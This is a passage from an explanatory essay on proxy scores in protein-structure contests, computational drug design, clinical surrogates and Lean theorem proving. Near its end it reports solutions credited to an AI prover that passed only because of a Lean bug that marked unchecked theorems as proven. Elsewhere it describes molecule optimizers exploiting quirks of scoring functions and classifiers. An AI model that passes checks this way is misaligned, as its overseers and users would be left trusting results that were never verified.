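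Close to this limit, a prediction may score low because the experimental structure is wrong, and a perfect score would then require reproducing the error. The CASP16 assessor for cryo-EM compared the computed and experimental structures with the raw experimental maps, and suggested possible corrections to three of the experimental structures.

A structure that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine is now often available within hours. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Others have kept building on the approach. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an open atlas of structures from ESMFold2 that greatly enlarged the known range of proteins.

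Most users of such an atlas have no experimental structure to compare a prediction with, so they need to know when to trust it. CASP also scores this. For CASP16, one team generated about 8,040 candidate structures for many of the targets, and contestants had to pick out the most accurate. On the harder single proteins, the candidates chosen using AlphaFold2's own accuracy estimates typically scored only about 0.02 below the best candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those chosen by the best independent methods scored about 0.05 below it.

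Programs that learn to predict structures don't automatically acquire this ability. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it. They did barely better than chance at choosing among several attempts.

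### Moving parts, RNA and complexes

Many proteins work by changing shape. Haemoglobin, for instance, shifts when it picks up oxygen. Other proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape, and some of these disordered stretches are essential to the protein's function. A program that predicts one state of such a protein can get a perfect score on the original task and still miss how the protein works.

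CASP16 included ten targets that each have more than one distinct shape, or state. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that some groups modeled both states reasonably accurately for five of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count those five as partial successes but judge the state of the art to be very poor. Groups predicted a previously unknown state with high accuracy in only one case, and the Protein Data Bank already held distantly related proteins in that state.

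It's also harder to say what a correct answer is than it was with a single structure, when the assessors could agree on what the answer looked like. If a program predicts a shape that the experiment didn't find, the program may be wrong, or the experiment may have missed a shape the protein sometimes takes. One CASP16 test concerned a flexible six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Contestants could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how common each one was. The assessors compared the submissions with data from X-ray scattering and nuclear magnetic resonance. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted the X-ray data didn't rank highly on the magnetic resonance data.

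Some RNA molecules also fold into working shapes. Programs did badly on most of the 42 RNA targets in CASP16 unless the archive contained a related structure to use as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call both old and new methods "woefully inadequate" without one. The programs usually found the standard base pairs, the kind that hold DNA together, but not the unusual ones. For one target, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs in the experimental structure and added one that wasn't there.

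RNA-Puzzles is a series of blind contests in RNA structure prediction. In slides on the contests, Miao (2026) lists overall topology, unusual base pairs and physical realism among the persistent problems. A single geometric score can miss such faults, so assessors use measures designed for RNA and also inspect models by hand.

The weak RNA results also suggest that CASP deserves only part of the credit for AlphaFold. RNA researchers had blind contests too, but deep learning still hasn't given them anything comparable. RNA may be harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer known RNA structures are available for training. The archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. A contest with a clear score probably helped protein researchers a great deal, but they also had decades of experimental structures, which laboratories had mostly collected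 for other purposes.

Results for complexes, in which several proteins bind together, fall in between. The best predictions in CASP16 averaged about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the predicted contacts match the real ones. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize were especially hard. An antibody and a virus protein don't share a long evolutionary history, so a program probably has no record of paired mutations to use.

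Earlier rounds had also made predicting complexes easier than it is in ordinary research, because the organizers told contestants how many copies of each chain a complex contained. A biologist studying a new complex may not know this. When the CASP16 organizers withheld the numbers at first, many groups still worked them out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes. The rest were harder, and scores from earlier rounds did not reflect that difficulty.

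### A correct structure did not give the binding strength

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, and one use of protein structures is to find them. Chemists call these molecules ligands. They want to know a ligand's pose (where it sits and in what position) and its affinity (how strongly it binds). CASP16 tested predictions of both, mostly on compounds from the drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia.

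Contestants predicted the ligand poses fairly well. The best averaged 0.69 over 229 targets on a 0-to-1 measure of contacts between ligand and protein. The assessors later ran AlphaFold3, which averaged 0.80. The AlphaFold3 run wasn't blind, but they checked that the program hadn't trained on data unavailable to the contestants.

Whether these results are good enough depends on the threshold for success. Computational chemists usually count a pose as a success if its RMSD is at most 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, and suggest 1 Å. AlphaFold3's median was just over 1 Å, so about half of its poses would meet the stricter threshold. Most of these compounds also resembled ones already in the archive, and such programs can do much worse on new kinds of complex.

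For affinity, the assessors scored how well each group ranked the ligands of a given protein, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of ligands and checks whether the prediction puts the stronger binder first. With no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

If the true order is A, B, C and a program ranks them A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ is 1/3. Random guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes a format in which groups could submit absolute affinities, relative affinities or just a ranking. Gilson and colleagues chose τ because it can compare all three. But τ ignores the size of the differences. A program can predict a twofold difference where the true one is a thousandfold without lowering its score, provided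 it gets the order right.

The best group reached a τ of 0.42, which corresponds to ranking about 71% of pairs correctly. Even a perfect program wouldn't score 1, because the measurements contain errors. To estimate what it would score, the assessors assumed that a measured affinity could be off by a factor of about three. They added random errors of that size to the real data 1,000 times and computed τ between each noisy version and the original. The average was about 0.73, or between 86% and 87% of pairs, so experimental error explains only part of the best group's shortfall.

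After the first predictions were in, the CASP16 organizers released the experimental structures of the complexes and invited groups to predict the affinities again. The rankings didn't improve, which suggests that inaccurate poses weren't the main obstacle. Gilson and colleagues note that earlier drug-design contests had the same result. They suspect that a key limitation is the scoring functions, the formulas that turn a structure into an estimate of binding strength.

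This is the clearest evidence in CASP16 that structural accuracy, which the field had spent decades improving, was not enough for the next goal of predicting affinity. With the methods these groups used, even perfect poses would not have made affinity predictions much more accurate.

Binding strength should be hard to predict from a single static structure because it depends on the difference in free energy between the bound and unbound states. When a ligand binds, it gives up contact with the surrounding water and loses some of its freedom to move, and the protein may become stiffer. A tenfold difference in affinity corresponds to only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole at room temperature, while the separate contributions are often much larger and mostly cancel. A static structure of the bound state shows which atoms touch, but not the unbound state or how much either state moves.

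The result does not show that accurate structures are useless for predicting affinity. No group used free-energy simulations, a well-regarded method that starts from a structure and follows how the atoms move. These simulations might have made better use of the true poses. The test also covered only two proteins, and 123 of its 140 affinities were for a single enzyme. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* calls the ligand part the most relevant to the drug industry in CASP's history, but cautions that its 229 structures involved only a handful of proteins.

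### Changing the contest once a task is solved

After AlphaFold2's success, the organizers dropped three categories from the 2022 round: predicting which residues touch, refining rough models, and judging the accuracy of other people's models of single proteins. They also added trial categories for RNA, ligands and molecules with several shapes. The weak results described above exist because the organizers made these changes when they could have kept scoring ordinary single proteins and reporting medians above 90.

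The organizers went further in the 2026 round. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) describes the main goal as promoting breakthroughs on problems where deep learning has not yet produced them, especially problems of practical importance. Immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets, got their own category. For single proteins, the focus moved to difficult targets, including viral or parasite proteins with few known relatives and chains or complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids. Groups that predict RNA structures or ligand poses must now also estimate their own accuracy.

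Choosing what counts as difficult takes some guesswork. The CASP17 list includes proteins embedded in cell membranes, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that recent predictions for these were as accurate as for other proteins. That finding rests on only 15 membrane units from three rounds, so the organizers may be right to keep testing. The description of CASP17 also lists complexes with ligands but doesn't mention predicting affinities, which had gone so badly two years earlier. If the contest itself leaves affinities out, the organizers will learn little from better poses about whether affinities have become easier to predict.

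Contestants do seem to follow the categories. CASP began with proteins, but the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 103 groups working on RNA and 99 on single-protein structures, as counted during the season. They had submitted 9,743 RNA predictions and 3,371 for single proteins, though some of that difference reflects how many targets of each kind the organizers had released.

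Changing the tasks makes it harder to compare one round with another. The average score may rise because programs improved or because targets were easier, and the CASP16 assessors suspected that easier targets explained part of that year's gain on complexes. The organizers try to limit this problem by also applying the previous round's criteria where they can. They also depend on laboratories for suitable targets, and in CASP16 they found fewer proteins with several known shapes than they had hoped.

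The CASP17 organizers planned to release the results the day before their conference in Rome, due to open on 30 November 2026. That day Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, wrote that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first for single proteins, complexes overall, immune complexes and working out how many copies of each chain a complex contains. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidate structures.

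The report, based on information from the supercomputing centre, gives rankings but no accuracy figures. A team can come first on immune complexes while getting most of them wrong, if every other team does worse. So these first places don't show whether CASP17 ended the plateau the organizers saw in 2024, but they suggest that combining and selecting predictions from several programs, which had already helped in CASP16, is still a strong approach.

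### Whether prediction solves the folding problem

Gilson and colleagues describe the folding problem as predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence alone. They write that after AlphaFold one could regard it as at least partly solved. On this view, how a protein folds is a different question. Sailors used tide tables to decide when to leave harbour long before anyone could explain tides.

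Others think prediction without explanation leaves the original problem open. Anfinsen's experiments were about what makes a protein fold, and many biologists wanted to predict structures partly because they expected to learn this along the way. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) says AlphaFold was the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to that time and raised "deep questions about why we do science".

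Part of this disagreement is only about what to call the problem. It matters more whether people lose anything in practice by having the structure without the mechanism, and sometimes they probably do. In the most common form of cystic fibrosis, a channel protein lacks one amino acid. Most copies fold badly, and the cell destroys them before they reach its surface. Even an exactly correct finished structure doesn't show where the folding goes wrong. An explanation would have been valuable, but chemists found the first drugs that help this protein fold largely by testing many compounds on cells, before anyone had worked out the mechanism in detail.

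AlphaFold's high scores don't prove that it has learned the physics of folding. The same physical forces determine which other shapes a protein can take and how tightly a drug binds to it, and success at predicting single structures hasn't carried over reliably to predicting either. AlphaFold3 can do more than look up old answers, though. When Gilson and colleagues ran it on a human protein with no known binding site and no similar complex in the archive, its predicted pose was within 0.5 Å of the experimental one. Modeling the physics explicitly doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, since the traditional methods for RNA also failed when they had no template.

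In principle, the path a protein takes as it folds could also be made into a contest. Laboratories have measured how fast some proteins fold and have observed a few of them partly folded. But these measurements cover far fewer proteins than the Protein Data Bank, which holds more than 200,000 structures, so there is much less data for training or testing a program. A program might also predict folding speeds accurately without helping anyone understand why proteins fold as they do. Biologists would still have to read and debate an explanation to judge whether it is any good.

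## Drug design: scoring molecules by computed stand-ins for a medicine

A medicine is worth taking if it helps patients live longer or feel better and these benefits outweigh its harms. Only trials in people can show this, and they take years, so drug researchers rank their candidates by quicker measurements. The quickest are scores that a computer calculates from a molecule's structure, often before anyone has made the molecule. Programs that design molecules mostly optimize these scores. Roughly, each measurement in the table stands in for the one above it.

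| Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Clinical outcome, such as survival | Rare or late side effects; patients unlike those in the trial |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as heart rhythm | Harm that reaches the patient by another route |
| Animal or cell assay | Whether the drug's target matters in the human disease |
| Binding strength | Absorption, breakdown in the liver, toxicity |
| Docking score | Surrounding water, movement of the protein, whether anyone can make the molecule |
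| Property formula | The target and the disease |

### A surrogate that improved while patients died

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint concerns heart rhythm. After a heart attack, many people have frequent extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Moskowitz recounts cardiologists' persuasive explanation that damaged tissue produced stray electrical activity, which could set off a fatal rhythm. They therefore expected that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well.

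The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. Its researchers enrolled only people who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. They gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs (5.7%) had died from arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo (2.2%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from any cause at 2.5 times the risk on placebo.

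Both drugs block sodium channels, which help carry the electrical signal through heart muscle. Blocking them suppresses the extra beats, but in a scarred heart it can also slow the signal in a way that starts a lethal rhythm. The count of extra beats measured only the first effect. Moskowitz points out that better optimization wouldn't have helped, since the drugs did reduce the extra beats.

Whether a surrogate is reliable depends on what else the drug does and who takes it. Lowering blood pressure with the usual drugs does prevent strokes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also wrongly extended CAST's result to kinds of heart disease the trial didn't include.

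### Animals, cells and the choice of target

Long before a trial, researchers choose a target, the protein the drug is supposed to act on. They usually choose it because published experiments in cells or rodents suggest that it plays a part in the disease. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an analysis by Prinz and colleagues of 57 drug projects at one company. The company ended more than two thirds of them because its own results differed too much from the published ones. Begley and Ellis could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. These figures are rough, because researchers don't agree on what counts as reproducing a result.

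Even sound animal results often fail to carry over to people. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomized trials in humans, and there is no evidence that animal stroke research translates to patients. A molecule can bind perfectly to its target, pass every laboratory test and still do nothing for patients if the target doesn't matter in the human disease.

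Binding strength leaves out most of what happens between swallowing a pill and feeling its effects. The molecule has to dissolve, pass through the gut wall, survive the liver and reach the right tissue. It must also have little effect on other proteins. Several drugs left the market because they also blocked hERG, a potassium channel in the heart that was unrelated to their intended use.

### Scannell and Bosley's model

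Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though chemists became much faster at making and testing molecules. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) suggests that faster testing couldn't make up for the tests becoming worse at predicting which molecules would work in patients.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate is a point whose coordinates are its results on various tests. The results correlate to different degrees with each other and with success in patients. Researchers set cut-offs and keep the candidates that pass, and the model gives the probability that these decisions are correct. When successes are rare, this probability is very sensitive to the correlations. They find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the clinical outcome can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold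 change in how many candidates researchers can test.

The normal distributions used earlier for picking the best of many candidates can illustrate this. Suppose a company wants a drug in the top 1% for benefit to patients, and one candidate's test result is three standard deviations above average. The candidate has about a 17% chance of being in that top 1% if the test correlates with benefit at 0.5, and about a 26% chance if the correlation is 0.6.

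A chain of proxies is worse because the correlations multiply if the errors at each link are independent. Suppose a computed score is four links away from the patient and each link has an illustrative correlation of 0.7. The score then correlates with benefit at $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. The best of a million molecules by this score would have an expected benefit of about 1.17 standard deviations above average. A company could do as well by picking the best of 13 random candidates with a test one link from the patient. That test could cost far more per candidate, though, so the computed score may still be worth using.

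Scannell and Bosley also hypothesize that validity fell because companies and academics lose interest in a disease once a good model has led to good treatments, which leaves researchers with the diseases whose models work badly. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows the true correlation for most laboratory models. Costs have also risen for other reasons, such as stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs.

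### Why one formula favours wax

In Scannell and Bosley's model, researchers choose among existing candidates. A program that designs molecules can instead generate new ones that score high, including kinds no chemist would consider. This can happen when the score is penalized logP, for example.

A chemist measures logP by shaking a compound with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and comparing its concentrations in the two layers. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the octanol-to-water ratio, so a compound with a logP of 3 is a thousand times more concentrated in the octanol. A drug needs a moderate value because it has to dissolve in watery fluids and pass through fatty membranes. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 5.

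Penalized logP subtracts two penalties from logP, and the usual task is to make the result as high as possible:

$$J(m) = \text{logP}(m) - \text{SA}(m) - \text{ring penalty}(m).$$

SA, the synthetic accessibility score, estimates how hard a molecule $m$ is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard). The ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms. Now take a plain chain of $n$ carbon atoms with their hydrogens. In the software that most researchers use, each extra link in the chain adds about 0.39 to the computed logP. The chain has no rings, and SA can't exceed 10, so

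$$J \ge 0.39n - 10,$$

which grows without limit as the chain gets longer. Chains of 20 to 40 carbons are the main ingredient of candle wax. The two penalties look like safeguards, but one has a maximum and the other never applies to a chain.

*Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that maximizing logP comes down to adding carbon atoms wherever possible. But *Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (2020) gives a chain of sulfur atoms as the best known answer, presumably because each sulfur atom adds more to the computed logP than a carbon atom does. The learning agents kept getting stuck on carbon chains, so the researchers had them start from a sulfur atom.

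The score has no natural maximum, so the top score mostly reflects how large a molecule the program may build. One method in *Molecule Design by Latent Space Energy-Based Modeling and Gradual Distribution Shifting* (2023) reached 26.4 with a limit on length and 158 without one. *TRACE* (November 2026) tested two methods with a limit of 60 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Their best molecules averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms. The higher-scoring method produced long oily chains and, in some runs, unusual phosphorus-rich groups.

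Researchers knew about the problem early. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (2017) says that maximizing logP is chemically undesirable, but uses the score anyway to allow comparison with other methods. That is reasonable, but the comparison is fair only if every method has the same limit on molecule size. *TRACE* imposes such a limit and reports the score only as a diagnostic, separate from its main results.

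The quantitative estimate of drug-likeness, or QED, is better behaved. It compares eight properties of a molecule with those of approved drugs: weight, logP, polar surface area, rotatable bonds, aromatic rings, groups that can donate hydrogen bonds, groups that can accept them, and fragments that chemists regard as warning signs. Each property gets a desirability $d_i$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_i$, and

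$$\text{QED} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln d_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right).$$

The score is a weighted geometric mean, so one very bad property lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. With equal weights, seven properties at a perfect 1 and one at 0.01 give 0.56, while an ordinary average would give 0.88. The formula includes logP, but a value as high as a wax's lowers the score.

As a benchmark, QED has the opposite problem to penalized logP. In the same 2023 comparison, several very different methods reach a best QED of exactly 0.948, so the score can't separate them. QED also doesn't depend on the disease or the target, so a drug-like molecule with a QED of 0.948 may not bind to anything useful.

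### Adding one carbon atom

Some benchmarks ask a program to produce a variety of new molecules that resemble known ones, rather than the best molecule. *GuacaMol* (2018) includes such tests. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) tried a deliberately useless method called AddCarbon on this kind of task. AddCarbon inserts one carbon atom at a random place in the text formula of a molecule from the training data, and keeps the result if it is a valid molecule that isn't already in the data.

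The figures below are from a summary of the paper by Heidenreich, in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*. The last column shows how closely the whole set resembles real molecules, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Method | Novelty | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying training molecules | 0.000 | 0.929 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.912 | 0.913 |
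| VAE (another neural network) | 0.974 | 0.863 |

AddCarbon beat every neural network except the LSTM on resemblance. It could do this because the novelty test rejects only exact copies, so adding one atom to a copied molecule makes it count as novel, and the resulting set still looks much like the original. This doesn't prove that the LSTM was also making trivial changes, but the benchmark couldn't rule it out.

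Renz and colleagues' other experiment tested scores learned from data. They took laboratory results for three drug targets, split each dataset in half, and trained a classifier on one half to predict which molecules are active. Three optimizers then designed molecules to raise this classifier's score. The researchers also tracked two control scores, one from a classifier trained on the same half with a different random seed and one from a classifier trained on the other half. If the new molecules were active, all three scores should have risen together. Instead, the optimized score rose above both control scores, and the score from the classifier trained on the other half sometimes fell.

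Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimizers were exploiting quirks of one particular classifier. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They found that the classifiers disagreed about molecules held out of training, even with no optimizer involved. For the protein EGFR, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data. The datasets had only 40 to 140 active molecules each. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the classifiers agreed to begin with, the gap didn't appear.

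So the gap may be only the shortfall expected from selecting on a noisy score. But Langevin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out exploitation, and the molecules themselves gave reason to suspect it. According to Heidenreich, the high scorers often contained nitrogen–fluorine bonds, reactive groups and long chains of atoms other than carbon, which a medicinal chemist would reject on sight. The training data probably included few such molecules, since chemists seldom make them, so the classifiers had little basis for scoring them lower.

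### Molecules that nobody can make

Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, measured how often a design is practical to make. They used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to chemicals that a laboratory can buy. When programs generated molecules without optimization, ASKCOS found routes for about as many of them as for molecules in the training data. When programs optimized molecules for the harder design tasks, ASKCOS found routes for only 30.2% of the top 100, compared with 68.3% of molecules in the training database, ChEMBL. For some tasks, it found routes for none or almost none of the top 100.

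Gao and Coley then multiplied the design score by a rescaled version of SA, the same estimate that fails to restrain penalized logP. The share of molecules with a route rose to 80.2%. In a product with limited range, a poor SA value can lower the whole score, and a molecule can't make up for it by growing. The best design scores fell, in some tasks by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and Coley accept this because a computed score is useless if nobody can make and test the molecule.

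ASKCOS is also a proxy. It found routes for only 60.8% of molecules from ZINC, a database of compounds for sale, so it probably misses many that chemists can make. But it applied the same standard to optimized and unoptimized molecules, and the drop between them is too large for its mistakes alone to explain.

A chemist can avoid most of the problem by searching only molecules that suppliers already know how to make. Gao and Coley cite a screen by Lyu and colleagues, who ranked 99 million such molecules by computer and ordered 51 from the top of the list. The supplier made 86% of them. In the same work, a second screen led to a compound that binds extremely tightly to a dopamine receptor. But even a search of billions of molecules covers only a minute fraction of the possible ones, since chemists often estimate that there are more than $10^{60}$.

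### Docking scores and impossible poses

Lyu and colleagues ranked their molecules by docking. A docking program tries many positions, or poses, of a molecule in a pocket of the target protein and estimates how strongly the molecule would bind in each. It outputs the best pose and a score in units of energy, where lower is better. Unlike QED, the score depends on the target. *DOCKSTRING* (García-Ortegón, Simm and colleagues, 2021) reports that docking usually takes less than a minute per molecule and that its scores correlate with measured binding for some families of proteins. The correlation is often weak, and CASP16 showed that ranking binding strengths is hard even with better methods.

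Docking programs add up favourable contacts, so large molecules tend to score well whether or not they would make good drugs. García-Ortegón and colleagues therefore combine docking with QED. For a blood-clotting protein called F2, a program has to minimize

$$f(m) = s(m, \text{F2}) + 10\,(1 - \text{QED}(m)),$$

where $s$ is the docking score. A molecule that docks at −12 with a QED of 0.4 gets −6, and one that docks at −9 with a QED of 0.9 gets −8 and wins.

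A physically impossible arrangement of atoms can also get a good docking score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Molecule Generation Models for De Novo Drug Design* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on such scores can favour unrealistic shapes or atoms that collide with the protein. Similarly, a pose predicted by a neural network can have an RMSD below 2 Å, a common threshold for success, even when the molecule's bonds are badly stretched. In 2024, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane released PoseBusters, which also checks bond lengths, the flatness of rings and overlaps with the protein. They found that the AI docking methods of the time often produced physically invalid poses and did poorly on unfamiliar proteins.

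Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Docking*, tested several newer systems, including AlphaFold3, without giving them the pocket's location. These systems generally beat conventional docking. But AlphaFold3 failed to give an accurate and physically valid pose for more than half of 122 complexes with uncommon kinds of pocket, even though some of these complexes may have been in its training data. The systems also had trouble reproducing the specific contacts between the molecule and the protein's amino acids, and chemists need those contacts to decide what to change.

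Morehead and colleagues then looked at complexes that AlphaFold3 couldn't have trained on. In most of the cases where it failed, its training data contained no protein with a similar sequence, which suggests that it relies on resemblance to known proteins. But the count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often AlphaFold3 succeeded without a similar protein in its training data. A company looking for a drug against a new kind of target should probably expect less accurate poses than the average benchmark result suggests.

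### What later benchmarks added

Early comparisons of design programs rarely limited how many molecules a program could score, which is unrealistic if each score stands for a laboratory experiment. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022) introduced a benchmark called PMO, which counts every scored molecule, including those used to train a program's own predictor. The paper compared 25 methods on 23 tasks. Several older methods outperformed more recent ones, so some of the apparent progress had depended on unlimited scoring.

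PMO's tasks still used simple properties. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with docking. In one kind of task, a molecule counts as a hit only if it docks well, has a QED of at least 0.5 and has an SA score of at most 5. Beating the QED and SA thresholds earns nothing extra, so a program can't make up for weak binding with a very high QED. In another kind, the molecule must bind to one protein pocket and less strongly to a similar one, which stands in for avoiding side effects. Developers tune their programs on 11 tasks, and the score comes from 14 others.

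Saturn produced the most hits, about 56% of the 3,000 molecules it could score per task, while ChemLlama was best at telling similar pockets apart. Simonyan and colleagues inspected the molecules by eye and saw no strange structures, which is an improvement on wax and sulfur chains. That inspection doesn't show that the molecules would bind, let alone work. The benchmark leaves out solubility and toxicity, as its designers acknowledge. Docking the same molecule twice can also give different scores, so a program that scores thousands of molecules will favour some that scored well by chance.

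Other researchers build the need for a synthesis route into the game. One reward in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the geometric mean of four parts, one of which is zero unless a planning program finds a route. If the program finds no route, the whole reward is zero, however well the molecule docks. Gao, Luo and Coley (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Navigating Synthesizable Chemical Space*, go further by restricting the permitted outputs. Their program, SynFormer, generates a recipe from purchasable ingredients, and the molecule is the recipe's expected product. This removes most unmakeable designs without any penalty to tune, although a planned reaction can still fail in the lab.

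### Drugs from AI in clinical trials

In a first count of AI-derived drugs tested in people, published in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual industry rate. About 40% had succeeded in phase 2, close to the usual rate, though only about ten of those trials had been completed. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug and whether it reaches the blood in useful amounts. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. The early results therefore suggest that AI has helped companies make molecules that are better tolerated and reach the blood more reliably, but not yet that it has helped them choose better targets.

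A drug that makes diseased cells look healthier may not help patients. The company Recursion used AI to analyse microscope images of diseased cells and found that an existing compound, REC-994, made them look healthier. It then tested the drug in people with a disease that causes clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The drug was safe, and early brain scans looked promising, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit. Recursion dropped it in 2025.

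Rentosertib has done better so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is evidence for the target as well as the molecule, so it is more interesting than a good phase 1 result. But each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Lung capacity is also a surrogate, though regulators accept it for this disease because patients whose capacity falls quickly tend to die sooner.

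Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone furthest. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten placebo in two large phase 3 trials, which measured how much patients' skin cleared. That is close to what people with psoriasis want from a drug, so little separates the measurement from the goal. Whether the drug counts as designed by AI is debatable, because Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger developed it largely with physics simulations, alongside machine learning. The simulations included free-energy calculations, which no group used in CASP16.

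The target also carried little risk, because zasocitinib acts on the same pocket of the protein TYK2 as deucravacitinib, a psoriasis drug that regulators had already approved. (Simonyan and colleagues use this pocket in their selectivity tasks.) The phase 3 trials therefore mainly tested whether computation could produce a good molecule for a target that doctors already trusted. Takeda has also set up a trial comparing the two drugs directly, which should help show whether a molecule designed to bind more selectively is any better for patients.

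## Theorem proving: whether the checked statement is the intended one

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Its examples include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

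However, the verdict applies to a formal statement, and someone first has to translate the mathematics into that statement. Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful, that is, whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant.

### What the kernel checks

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and states that $a + b = b + a$ for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$ (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after `:=` is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel works out what the proof establishes and compares it with the statement. If the proof cited a fact about multiplication, the kernel would reject it.

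Most proofs are far longer, so people write them with tactics, short commands that generate the detailed steps. Tactics are complicated and can have bugs, but the kernel checks the proofs they produce, so a buggy tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, as Lean's manual explains.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Usually the only axioms are three standard ones, and a single command lists any others. The Lean manual's chapter on checking proofs, *Validating a Lean Proof*, says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement". The kernel also accepts any valid proof, whatever its method. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, point out that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

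Even this limited guarantee is valuable. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches. But when a paper does come with Lean code, readers still have to check what the code proves. According to a passage of the same post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't even state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. In the code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem is one of the paper's corollaries.

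Faults in the software around the kernel have also let bad proofs through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean report success on theorems the kernel had never checked. At least three solutions credited to one AI prover relied on this bug.

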